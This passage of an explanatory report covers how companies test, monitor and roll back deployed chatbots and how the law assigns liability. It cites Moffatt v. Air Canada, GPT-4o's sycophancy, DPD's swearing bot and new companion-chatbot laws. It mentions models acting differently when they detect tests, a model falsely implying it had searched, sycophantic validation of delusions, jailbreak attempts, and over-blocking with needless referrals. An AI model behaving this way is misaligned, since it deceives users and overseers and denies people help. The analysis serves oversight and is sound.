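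When a fault's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, replay had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the faults where replay could be compared with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time and the usual prompts 54%. Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. A detector classified at least 98.9% of the examples in each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its rate for replayed conversations was much closer to its rate for real ones.

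The forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than an assumption of no change on only 11 of 20 kinds of fault, and a preplanned statistical test found no overall advantage. The largest error was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live service. A deployer should therefore test the whole product as customers will use it, including its filters, prompts and search.

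### What a clean test proves

Suppose a chatbot fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the chance of another. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, is about 3/n.

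GOV.UK Chat's safeguards stopped all 508 recorded attempts to trick it during the pilots. That result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about six per 1,000 attempts, the approximate 95% upper confidence limit (3/508).

Most users aren't trying to trick the chatbot. The pilots' users asked about 26,500 questions, so if each attempt was one question, about one in 52 was an attempt. At that rate, a million questions would include some 19,000 attempts, of which up to 113 could succeed. The true number of successes may be far lower, but the test can't show that it is zero.

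The calculation also assumes that the 508 attempts were independent, which they probably were not. One person may try ten versions of the same trick, and a guardrail that stops the first will probably stop the others. If the attempts amounted to only 50 different tricks, the limit would be 3/50, or 6%.

The attempts in the pilots were also not a fair sample of future ones. The pilots' users had been recruited or invited, whereas people who attack a public chatbot can share methods and retry those that nearly worked. The software changed between the two pilots, so part of the record covers an older version. DSIT was suitably cautious in recording that outside testers found the chatbot resilient but could not guarantee that every attempt would fail.

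A company would need three million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure happens less than once in a million trials. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a test of one million. The chance is about 10%. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

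In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test question by estimating its chance of producing a harmful reply, even if the model usually refuses. A question with a 1% chance will probably pass a single test, but if 100 people ask it, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. They then use the riskiest questions in a small test to estimate how risky the worst question in a much larger set would be.

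For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 questions does so once in 1,000 tries. These probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Under the pattern that Jones and colleagues found, it falls by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in questions. It would be 2.25 for 10,000 questions and about 1.69 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 questions would produce a harmful reply about once in 49 tries.

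In one study that used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is accurate enough to warn a company that problems may appear in wider use even if a small test finds none. But the method assumes that later questions resemble the test questions, and attackers will look for ones that don't.

### Two releases that went ahead despite warnings

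An OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning eager to please and agree. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) says users reported that it also supported delusions.

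Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, had experts chat with the model, and carried out safety tests. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the favourable user data.

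The A/B test could hardly have caught this fault, because many people like being agreed with. OpenAI had also begun training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the same kind of feedback counted in the A/B test. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with users would therefore do better in that test.

In OpenAI's defence, "slightly off" is a vague objection, and a company that abandoned every update a tester disliked would release few improvements. But the testers could have measured the problem within a day or so by giving the old and new models the same fifty bad plans, such as putting all one's savings into a friend's nightclub, and counting how often each model approved. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user data looks good.

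In December 2025, the Washington Post released "Your Personal Podcast", which uses AI to customise news podcasts for each user, despite an unfavourable measurement. Chappell (2025), in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*, reports that criticism of its accuracy began immediately. Staff described mispronunciations, misattributed or invented quotes, and a source's opinion presented as the newspaper's own.

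For *‘Iterate through’*, Tani (2025) obtained the results of the newspaper's internal tests. In three rounds, between 68% and 84% of scripts failed to meet its standards. Internal reviewers warned that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much without adding risk. The product team still recommended release with a label warning of possible errors, and planned to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom.

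These failure rates probably overstate how many scripts contained a serious error. Testers had to mark each script pass or fail, and to choose fail when in doubt, so an invented quote and a minor fault could count equally. The newspaper could have counted them separately and required, for example, no invented quotes in the last 300 scripts. Even then, the true rate of invented quotes could plausibly have been as high as one script in a hundred.

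A spokesperson defended the release as a beta, a normal stage before a full launch, and TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reported that the podcasts would continue. A beta can show what listeners want from a product. But it limits harm only by limiting who hears the errors, and calling the podcast a beta doesn't help someone who is falsely quoted in it. The newspaper could have tested the idea with one shared podcast a day, which an editor could check, though this would have removed most of the personalisation.

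### Rerunning old tests after every change

The parcel company DPD had used AI in its customer chat for several years, successfully by its own account. In January 2024, a customer, Ashley Beauchamp, got the chatbot to swear at him and write a poem about how terrible the company was. According to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, DPD blamed an error after a system update the previous day. One of Beauchamp's posts had 800,000 views within 24 hours.

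Beauchamp had asked the chatbot to exaggerate its hatred of DPD, but people will always make such requests, so they belong in the test set. DPD didn't explain what the update had changed or which tests it had run. If the earlier version reliably refused to swear, repeating such requests on the updated version would probably have revealed the difference before any customer noticed it.

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after any change to the model, system prompt, document collection or filter. It is needed because an update may improve one thing and unintentionally damage another. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of some faults often varied more while one model was in use than when a new model replaced it. Changes to the system prompt may be part of the reason, and testing only new models would miss their effects.

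Testers should also run each question more than once, because a generative chatbot's replies vary. If an update makes the chatbot swear in 5% of replies to a certain request, a single run will miss the problem 95% of the time. Using the 3/n rule in reverse, testers need 3/0.05 = 60 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Running all 400 questions 60 times would produce 24,000 replies, so the gas supplier might do this only for questions about leaks and run the rest a few times each.

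Staff should add each new fault found after release to the test set. The set will also go out of date. If a stored answer gives last year's energy prices, a chatbot that correctly gives this year's will fail the test.

### Monitoring after release

A company that reviews only flagged conversations can't estimate how many problems its filters miss, so it also needs to read a random sample of the rest. Suppose the gas supplier's chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day, a classifier flags 500, and reviewers find a real problem in 200 of those. Staff also read a random 1,000 of the other 99,500 and find problems in two. That suggests the classifier misses about 200 problems a day, as many as it catches. With only two cases the estimate is rough, and the true number could be anywhere from about 24 to 720.

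Customers also need an easy way to complain. A complaint button beside each answer can attach the conversation, so staff don't have to rely on the customer's memory of it. Staff should group complaints by subject so that repeated mistakes stand out. People harmed by an answer without having used the chatbot, such as someone misquoted in a podcast, need a contact address too.

Thumbs-up clicks are poor evidence of accuracy. A customer may click thumbs up when the chatbot wrongly tells her that she owes nothing, and thumbs down when it correctly tells her that she owes £300. Few people click at all, as New York's MyCity figures showed. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so conversations that receive one are worth reading. But a rising share of thumbs-up clicks may only mean that the chatbot has become more agreeable.

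Staff can investigate a complaint only if the log of the conversation still exists. In October 2025, GOV.UK Chat kept questions and answers for 12 months. Its software rejected any question containing an email address, phone number or card number in a common format, which kept some personal details out of the logs. Keeping logs for longer would expose more private information if they leaked. But someone who asked the chatbot about income in May 2025 might not report it to the tax office until January 2027, after the log of the chatbot's answer had been deleted.

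### Switching off, rolling back and explaining

When monitoring reveals a serious fault, staff need a quick way to switch off the AI. DPD was able to switch off only the AI part of its chat, and customers could still reach a person by phone or WhatsApp. Staff would be more reluctant to use a switch that shut down the whole help page. A company should also test the switch before launch.

A rollback restores an earlier version, so customers keep a working tool. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt first made sense because it was faster, though less dependable, and OpenAI could prepare the rollback in the meantime.

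Restoring the old model may not be enough. If the gas supplier has also changed its prompt and replaced its price pages, the old model might work badly with the new versions. The company needs to save compatible versions together and check that the restored combination still gives current prices. A staged rollout makes a rollback easier because fewer people have the faulty version, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the fault, as OpenAI's small A/B test showed.

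Afterwards, the company should publish an account of what happened, when, whom it affected, why the tests missed it and what will change. Willison (2025), a software developer, called OpenAI's first statement relatively thin, but thought it notable that the company had published one. The account OpenAI published on 2 May was much better. It gave dates and the order of the company's checks, and admitted that the company had made the wrong decision. It didn't estimate how many people acted on bad advice, which OpenAI may not have been able to find out.

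Records kept by outside organizations help other companies learn from such cases. The OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) preserves the basic facts, but software wrote it from public reports. Only DPD could have explained which change caused the swearing, and the brief statement the BBC quotes does not identify it.

### Who should do the testing

A company has to do most of the routine testing itself because it has the logs, knows when it is about to change something, and can rerun its tests within hours. But it also has money at stake in the launch date, and its staff may share the same assumptions about what could go wrong.

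In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that independent auditors should use confidential information to check the safety claims of leading AI developers. Publishing all of that information would not replace an audit, because some details would help attackers or competitors and others take expertise to interpret. Auditors who work with several companies can also compare them and pass on what works. The gas supplier could use a published audit when choosing a model, though the audit wouldn't cover the supplier's own prompt or price pages.

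Outside auditing has failed in other industries, as in the collapses of Enron and Wirecard, which Brundage and colleagues cite. They also warn about auditors who depend on a few large clients for most of their income. An audit can also turn into box-ticking, or give the public more confidence than its narrow scope justifies. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties and rules that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they may gain if outside auditing of AI is adopted.

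Government testers don't depend on clients' fees, but governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, which would also avoid giving one institution all the power over AI oversight. Government testing isn't automatically independent either. The AI Security Institute, which helped to test GOV.UK Chat, belongs to the same department as the team that built it.

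According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only the access that any customer has as of December 2025. They usually assessed a product once, even though companies often changed it afterwards. Evaluators who got more access depended on the company's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, they could rule out significant deception.

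Companies can stop cooperating with outside researchers. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) recalls that Facebook suspended the accounts of researchers studying its political advertising in 2021, and that Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023. Belli, who helped found Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, supports legal rights of access like those European researchers already have to social media data. He adds that chatbots are harder to study from outside than social networks because only the user and the company can see a conversation.

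Researchers without special access can still pose as customers. Common Sense Media did this with its teenage accounts, but it couldn't find out why parental alerts were missing. New York's auditors had the city's own records, so they could challenge how the city calculated its accuracy rate.

Outsiders can also replay public conversations through a new model. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a set of conversations that volunteers agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The resulting estimates of fault rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent conversations. About 64% of the time, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would show a given fault less often, which is better than guessing but too unreliable to justify approving or blocking a release.

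## Legal duties and liability

A company has more reason to act on its test results if the law makes it pay for harm or requires safeguards before harm occurs. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia issued a well-known decision about a chatbot's wrong answer in a dispute over less than a thousand dollars.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the reduced fares for people who fly because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its reply linked to a page stating that the airline doesn't reduce the fare after the trip. Moffatt paid full price for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduced fare within a week, and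 didn't get it. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The decision, Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), treats the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which means harming someone by carelessly telling them something untrue. Moffatt had to prove five things, and the tribunal found that all five were more likely than not:

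1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a customer.
2. The chatbot's statement was misleading.
3. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer, since customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
5. The reliance caused a loss, because Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

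Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. The airline also relied on its contract terms but didn't submit them, so that defence failed too.

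Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. The fares and taxes he lists give damages of $670.88, $20 more than he awarded, because two of his sums are each off by $10.

The ruling carries limited legal weight because courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decisions. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal academics, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, and Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on how it worked, so the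 same reasoning would apply to a generative chatbot.

The decision is unfavourable to companies that expect users to check a chatbot's links. The correct rule was on the page the chatbot linked to, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to compare two parts of the same website. A prominent warning that the chatbot might be wrong could have made Moffatt's reliance less reasonable, but the tribunal didn't have to consider that. It would have protected both sides better if the company had checked the chatbot's answer against the linked page.

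Moffatt also had unusually good evidence, including a screenshot and receipts. Someone who acts on a chatbot's answer without keeping a copy may have nothing to show a tribunal.

### What the rules require

Liability for careless statements applies after the harm, but lawmakers have also begun to require safeguards in advance. The table compares the European Union's AI Act with three laws on chatbots that form relationships with users. The California column follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) as the governor signed it in October 2025, and the Washington column follows the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026). China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026.

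| Duty | EU AI Act | California | Washington, from January 2027 | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users it is a machine | Yes, unless obvious | If they could mistake it for a person, and always for known minors | At the start and every three hours, or hourly for minors | Yes |
| Mark generated media | Yes | Not in this law | Not in this law | Yes |
| Self-harm procedure | None specific | Published, with referral to crisis services | The same, also covering eating disorders | Help, and prompt contact with a guardian or emergency contact |
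| Age measures | None specific | Extra duties towards known minors | The same, also for chatbots aimed at minors | Identify minors, and offer them no virtual partners or relatives |
| Human intervention | High-risk systems only | Not required | Optional | No takeover required |
| Reporting | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | Yearly to the state, from July 2027 | Yearly count of referrals, published | Safety assessments to the regulator |

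An ordinary shop's chatbot falls outside most of these rules. California excludes bots used only for customer service. Washington excludes them if they don't sustain a relationship and produce output likely to stir the user's emotions. China excludes customer service, question-answering and work assistants unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. In the EU, a shop that uses a chatbot has to make sure customers know it is a machine, but the AI Act doesn't require its answers about refunds to be correct. A customer who gets a wrong answer, as in the Air Canada case, still has to rely on the general law of negligence, contract or consumer protection.

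The position of general chatbots such as ChatGPT is less certain. California defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the California and Washington laws both focus on what a chatbot can do, while a similar Oregon law focuses more narrowly on how it behaves. A tool sold as a homework helper could therefore count as a companion in California if it remembers its users and talks to them like a friend.

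California's duties towards children apply only when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor, and neither American law requires age verification. In a test by Common Sense Media, ChatGPT called a user a 13-year-old while the account remained on adult settings. A lawyer for the child would argue that the company therefore knew the user was a minor, while the company's lawyer would argue that a model's output does not count as the company's knowledge. If the company's argument succeeds, a company could reduce its duties by finding out less about its users.

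The required break reminders have a similar weakness. California requires one at least every three hours during "continuing" interactions with a known minor, but the law doesn't specify whether starting a new chat resets the timer, as it seems to for ChatGPT's own reminders.

Besides disclosure, Washington's law requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent manipulation of minors, such as excessive praise meant to create attachment, guilt when the child wants to leave, or encouragement to keep secrets from parents. It also covers statements "designed to discourage taking breaks". ChatGPT's reply to a supposed teenager, "You don't have to stop talking to me", could come close to such a statement. But nobody designed that particular sentence, so a court would have to decide whether "designed" refers to the reply or to the training and instructions that made it likely.

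Enforcement also differs by state. In California, an injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If each missed reminder counts as a violation, a user could claim $40,000 for forty of them, but must first show that the failure caused an injury. Washington treats violations as unfair or deceptive practices under its consumer protection law.

The EU requires generated media to carry a machine-readable mark. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems launched from 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, and older ones by 2 December. The duty to tell people they are talking to a machine kept its original date of 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

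### Whether a person must take over in a crisis

China's regulator originally proposed the strongest human-intervention rule in any of these texts. Article 11 of its December 2025 draft required a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm, and required the company to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact (Cyberspace Administration of China, *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见*, 2025).

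The final text kept the draft's requirement to notify a guardian or emergency contact but dropped the requirement for human takeover. Article 13, as translated in full by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires companies to intervene with suitable help and promptly inform the guardian or emergency contact. These duties also apply when a user faces or has suffered a major financial loss. The draft had also required safety assessments to cover human takeovers, while the final version refers more generally to managing interventions.

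Cost may explain the change, though neither text gives a reason. Suppose an app has a million weekly users and 0.15% of them, the rate reported for ChatGPT, express suicidal thoughts or plans each week. Talking to each of these 1,500 people for half an hour would take 750 hours a week, or 25 staff who each spend 30 hours in conversations. The draft's trigger was narrower, so fewer users would need a conversation, but the staff would need training and someone would have to be available at all hours.

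Contacting a guardian costs less than having a trained person join the conversation, and it may bring the user help in person. But it may also alert an abusive parent. A trained person could ask the user who is safe to call, though a rule requiring prompt contact in every case may not leave time for that.

Washington lets companies choose between "automated or human-mediated" responses, and California requires only a referral notice. Oregon's law, which takes effect on the same day as Washington's, also covers users who continue to express suicidal thoughts after a referral. Operators must then follow clinical best practice for further interventions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). That rule addresses the problem in the Raine case, where OpenAI says ChatGPT directed the boy to help more than 100 times. Repeating the same hotline number that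 often would be difficult to defend as best practice.

### The European ban on nudification tools

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Two new bans apply from 2 December 2026. One covers systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material.

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal contained neither ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council, which represents national governments, added them to its negotiating position in March 2026, and that the European Parliament included a similar ban in its own position. By then the pictures from Grok had been in the news for more than two months.

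The bans cover apps sold for undressing people, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they also cover some systems not designed for that purpose, if they could reasonably be expected to produce such output. This is relevant to Grok, which was a general chatbot. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

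But the ban covers less than the public complaints did. According to the Council's summary, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the ban applies to nude images of real people and edits that remove clothes "to reveal intimate parts". Many of the pictures Grok posted showed women in bikinis or underwear, and whether the ban covers those will depend on how regulators and courts read the definition. It almost certainly doesn't cover an edit that removes a woman's hijab. Cuatrecasas adds that changing an existing picture isn't "manipulation" if the change neither exposes more of the person's intimate parts nor alters the nature of a sexual act shown in it. People can therefore crop or brighten a picture without breaking the ban, even if the person in it objects to the original.

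Software can't establish consent, so the safest way for a company to comply is to refuse to produce nude images of any real person, including the user.

### Gaps in European and British law

The AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or decide who gets credit. Companies must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, overrule their output and stop them, and must make that person aware of automation bias. A chatbot that answers questions about homework, household appliances or loneliness usually isn't classified as high-risk, even if its users are vulnerable.

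Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what the company intends it to do. A bank whose chatbot scores loan applicants must arrange human oversight, but the duty does not require anyone to review a general chatbot's conversations, even if it spends two months discussing suicide with a teenager. The Omnibus also delayed the duty. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (originally August 2027). The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), but guidelines can only interpret the existing list of high-risk systems.

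There is a case for exempting general chatbots from the duty. If somebody had to watch every conversation, no free chatbot could operate, and users would lose their privacy. A narrower duty could require trained staff for flagged emergencies, and the larger companies already have some such staff.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 leaves a gap because it mainly regulates services where users can encounter each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. Character.AI is in the first group because its users publish characters for other people to talk to. A chatbot that searches many websites may count as a search service. But a chatbot that only talks to one user at a time and doesn't search the web can fall outside the Act.

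Ofcom's Grok investigation covers pictures that Grok posted on X, where other users saw them, but not those made with the standalone Grok service. The same request to the same model could therefore fall inside or outside Ofcom's powers, depending on which app the user opened. Other laws, including data protection law and the criminal law on abuse images, still apply to private chatbots, but they don't give Ofcom a general power to ask whether such a chatbot protects a child who is talking about suicide.

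### Product liability and consumer protection

In the United States, families have relied mainly on lawsuits brought after a death. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes seven suits filed against OpenAI in California in November 2025, whose claims included negligence, wrongful death and product liability. The families wanted OpenAI to end chats when users discussed self-harm and to alert emergency contacts immediately when users expressed suicidal thoughts. Ending the chat would stop the model from giving further bad advice, but it could also leave the user alone in a crisis.

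Negligence concerns the company's conduct, for example whether it tested the model properly. Product liability concerns the product. A plaintiff can argue that its design was defective or that the company failed to warn of a danger it knew about. Many American courts judge a design by comparing its risks with the burden of a safer alternative. In simple form, the missing safeguard makes the design defective if

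B < (P₁ − P₂) × L

where B is the cost of the safeguard, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of harm without and with it, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a check on whole conversations would cost $5 million a year and reduce the expected number of deaths from one a year to one every two years. If a court valued a death at $12 million, the check would prevent $6 million of harm a year, and the company would have trouble justifying its absence. B should also include the harm done by false alarms. If those cost users another $2 million, the same check would no longer pass.

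These figures are invented, and juries don't usually work from a formula, but the example shows what evidence each side needs. Families need the company's records of how often the danger arose and what safeguards it considered, which is one reason they fight for internal documents. A company can defend itself by showing that a proposed safeguard would have blocked too many harmless conversations, if it has measured this.

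Courts developed product liability for things like cars and ladders, so companies argue that a chatbot's words aren't a product. In May 2025, the federal judge hearing Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI allowed product claims to proceed if they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties later settled, so that distinction was not tested at trial.

On 14 October 2026, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Florida had sued in June. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the states allege that OpenAI told the public its chatbot was safe, although the chatbot's design put children and other vulnerable people in danger.

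Consumer protection law suits this argument because it focuses on what the company told the public. A state can usually obtain a penalty for a misleading safety claim without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death, but it may need more direct proof of harm to obtain damages. The disadvantage is that a company that says nothing about safety, or only something vague, is harder to accuse of deception than one that makes definite promises, though some laws also prohibit unfair practices.

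The states also claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. American states have used this theory against tobacco and opioid makers, with mixed results. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that Nebraska also relies on a law about age-appropriate online design. Separate suits under different laws let each state use its strongest claim, but they could leave OpenAI with conflicting orders about the same product.

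The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. They also want the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), which notes that no court has established the allegations. Some states want the company to delete data it took unlawfully from minors. Another demand, which has little to do with children's chats, would bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that no system is perfect and that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

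The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law nationally, has so far moved more slowly on companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions, how they limit children's use and how they inform parents. It used its power to demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). Such a study can force companies to disclose things that outside testers can't see, but it doesn't require them to change anything.

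### Free speech, causation and terms of use

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, and a court order to pay damages can count as punishment. AI companies argue that chatbot replies deserve the same protection as books, or at least that users have a right to receive the replies. Few people would want a novelist to be liable whenever a troubled reader imitated a character.

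In Garcia's case, the judge was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Plaintiffs try to avoid this open question by challenging the product's design, such as missing age checks or a warning system that leads to no action. This works well for the claim that OpenAI flagged Adam Raine's messages and did nothing, because that claim doesn't depend on the wording of any reply. It works less well for the claim that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his parents, because the alleged harm comes from what the chatbot said.

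The same division affects the new statutes. A requirement to disclose that a chatbot is a machine is relatively easy to defend because it compels a short factual notice. Washington's ban on excessive praise and simulated loneliness is more likely to face a constitutional challenge because it regulates what a chatbot may express. The state can answer that it is regulating a commercial technique used on children.

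Causation was easy to prove in Moffatt's case, because Moffatt booked both flights in reliance on one answer. Causation is much harder to prove after a suicide. OpenAI argues that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts for years and got information elsewhere. His parents must show that ChatGPT made a legally sufficient difference, but not that it was the only cause. Victims of an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge must also connect the company's conduct to another person's crime.

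Statistics about a safeguard help only if its effect is large. Let R be the risk without the safeguard divided by the risk with it. Under simple assumptions, the probability that the missing safeguard caused a particular death is

(R − 1) / R

If the safeguard would have halved the risk, R is 2 and the probability is 50%, just short of "more likely than not". If it would have cut the risk to a third, the probability is 67%. A safeguard that prevents 40% of deaths would save many lives, but no individual family could win on that statistic alone. The family would also need evidence from the conversation, such as a plan the user abandoned and then resumed after a reply. Regulators and states don't face this difficulty when they enforce a duty to have the safeguard.

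Companies also cite their terms of use. OpenAI says that Adam broke its terms, and xAI's terms make users responsible for what they generate. Such terms may limit what an adult customer can claim, but they are a weaker defence against a child, and weaker still against someone who never agreed to them, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger altered or a pupil injured in a shooting. They also don't normally stop a state from enforcing its own laws. If a company knows that thousands of users break a rule every day, the rule is poor evidence that the company took reasonable care.

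### Disclaimers and over-blocking

One objection to all these duties is that companies will meet them in the cheapest way, by adding notices and refusing more requests. The concern about notices finds some support in California's law, which the Future of Privacy Forum calls the most limited and disclosure-focused of the three state laws. A California Legislature bill analysis records that amendments replaced outside audits with companies' own reports, and that the bill lost some supporters as a result.

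California will collect the number of crisis referrals, which may encourage companies to raise the count by giving hotline numbers to people who don't need them. ChatGPT already gave needless referrals when testers asked about attention deficit disorder. The count also doesn't show whether anyone called or whether the user was still in danger the next day.

Over-blocking follows from the way penalties work. Suppose a company expects to lose L if it answers a harmful request and c if it refuses a harmless one. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, refusing costs the company less when pL > (1 − p)c, which is the same as

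p > c / (L + c)

With c at $1 and L at $1,000, the company refuses anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If a new law raises L to $100,000, the cut-off falls to about 0.001%. None of the four laws in the table sets a specific penalty for refusing a harmless request, so c is usually just what the company loses by annoying a customer.

China's rules ban virtual partners and relatives for minors but allow them for adults, as long as companies don't encourage dependence. Yet the two largest consumer apps, Doubao and Qwen, announced in early July that they would shut down all user-made characters around the 15 July deadline. In March, Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and Qwen about 166 million. Just Security describes adults who lost characters modelled on dead relatives with about ten days' notice, and parents who were relieved. Many smaller apps kept running,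 so some users may have moved to companies with weaker safeguards.

The fines are too small to explain such caution. The highest is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). But regulators can also order a company to stop the service. The rules don't define precisely how much emotional interaction brings a product under them, and a large company has little reason to risk a violation to find out.

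Supporters of regulation can reply that these failures come from the wording of particular duties. When a law requires a notice, companies predictably provide a notice. Oregon's law instead addresses what the company does when the first referral hasn't worked, and Washington's targets the techniques that keep a child talking. In the Moffatt decision, a link to the right information did not excuse the wrong answer. Even the Chinese companies left their general assistants running, because the rules distinguished those from companions.

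Companies do act without a specific statute, but often only after someone has been harmed. Grok's makers limited its editing of strangers' photographs only after a public scandal, and OpenAI introduced parental controls after the Raine family sued.

The reply is more convincing about disclaimers than about over-blocking, because even a well-written duty usually penalises companies for allowing harmful output but not for refusing harmless requests. Lawmakers could address this by requiring companies to report how many harmless requests they refuse, based on a random sample that independent reviewers mark. They could also give companies that meet a tested standard some protection from penalties, though too easy a standard would protect careless companies too. The first reports under California's law are due from July 2027. Besides the number of referrals, the state could ask how many users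 still expressed suicidal thoughts after a referral and what the company did next.
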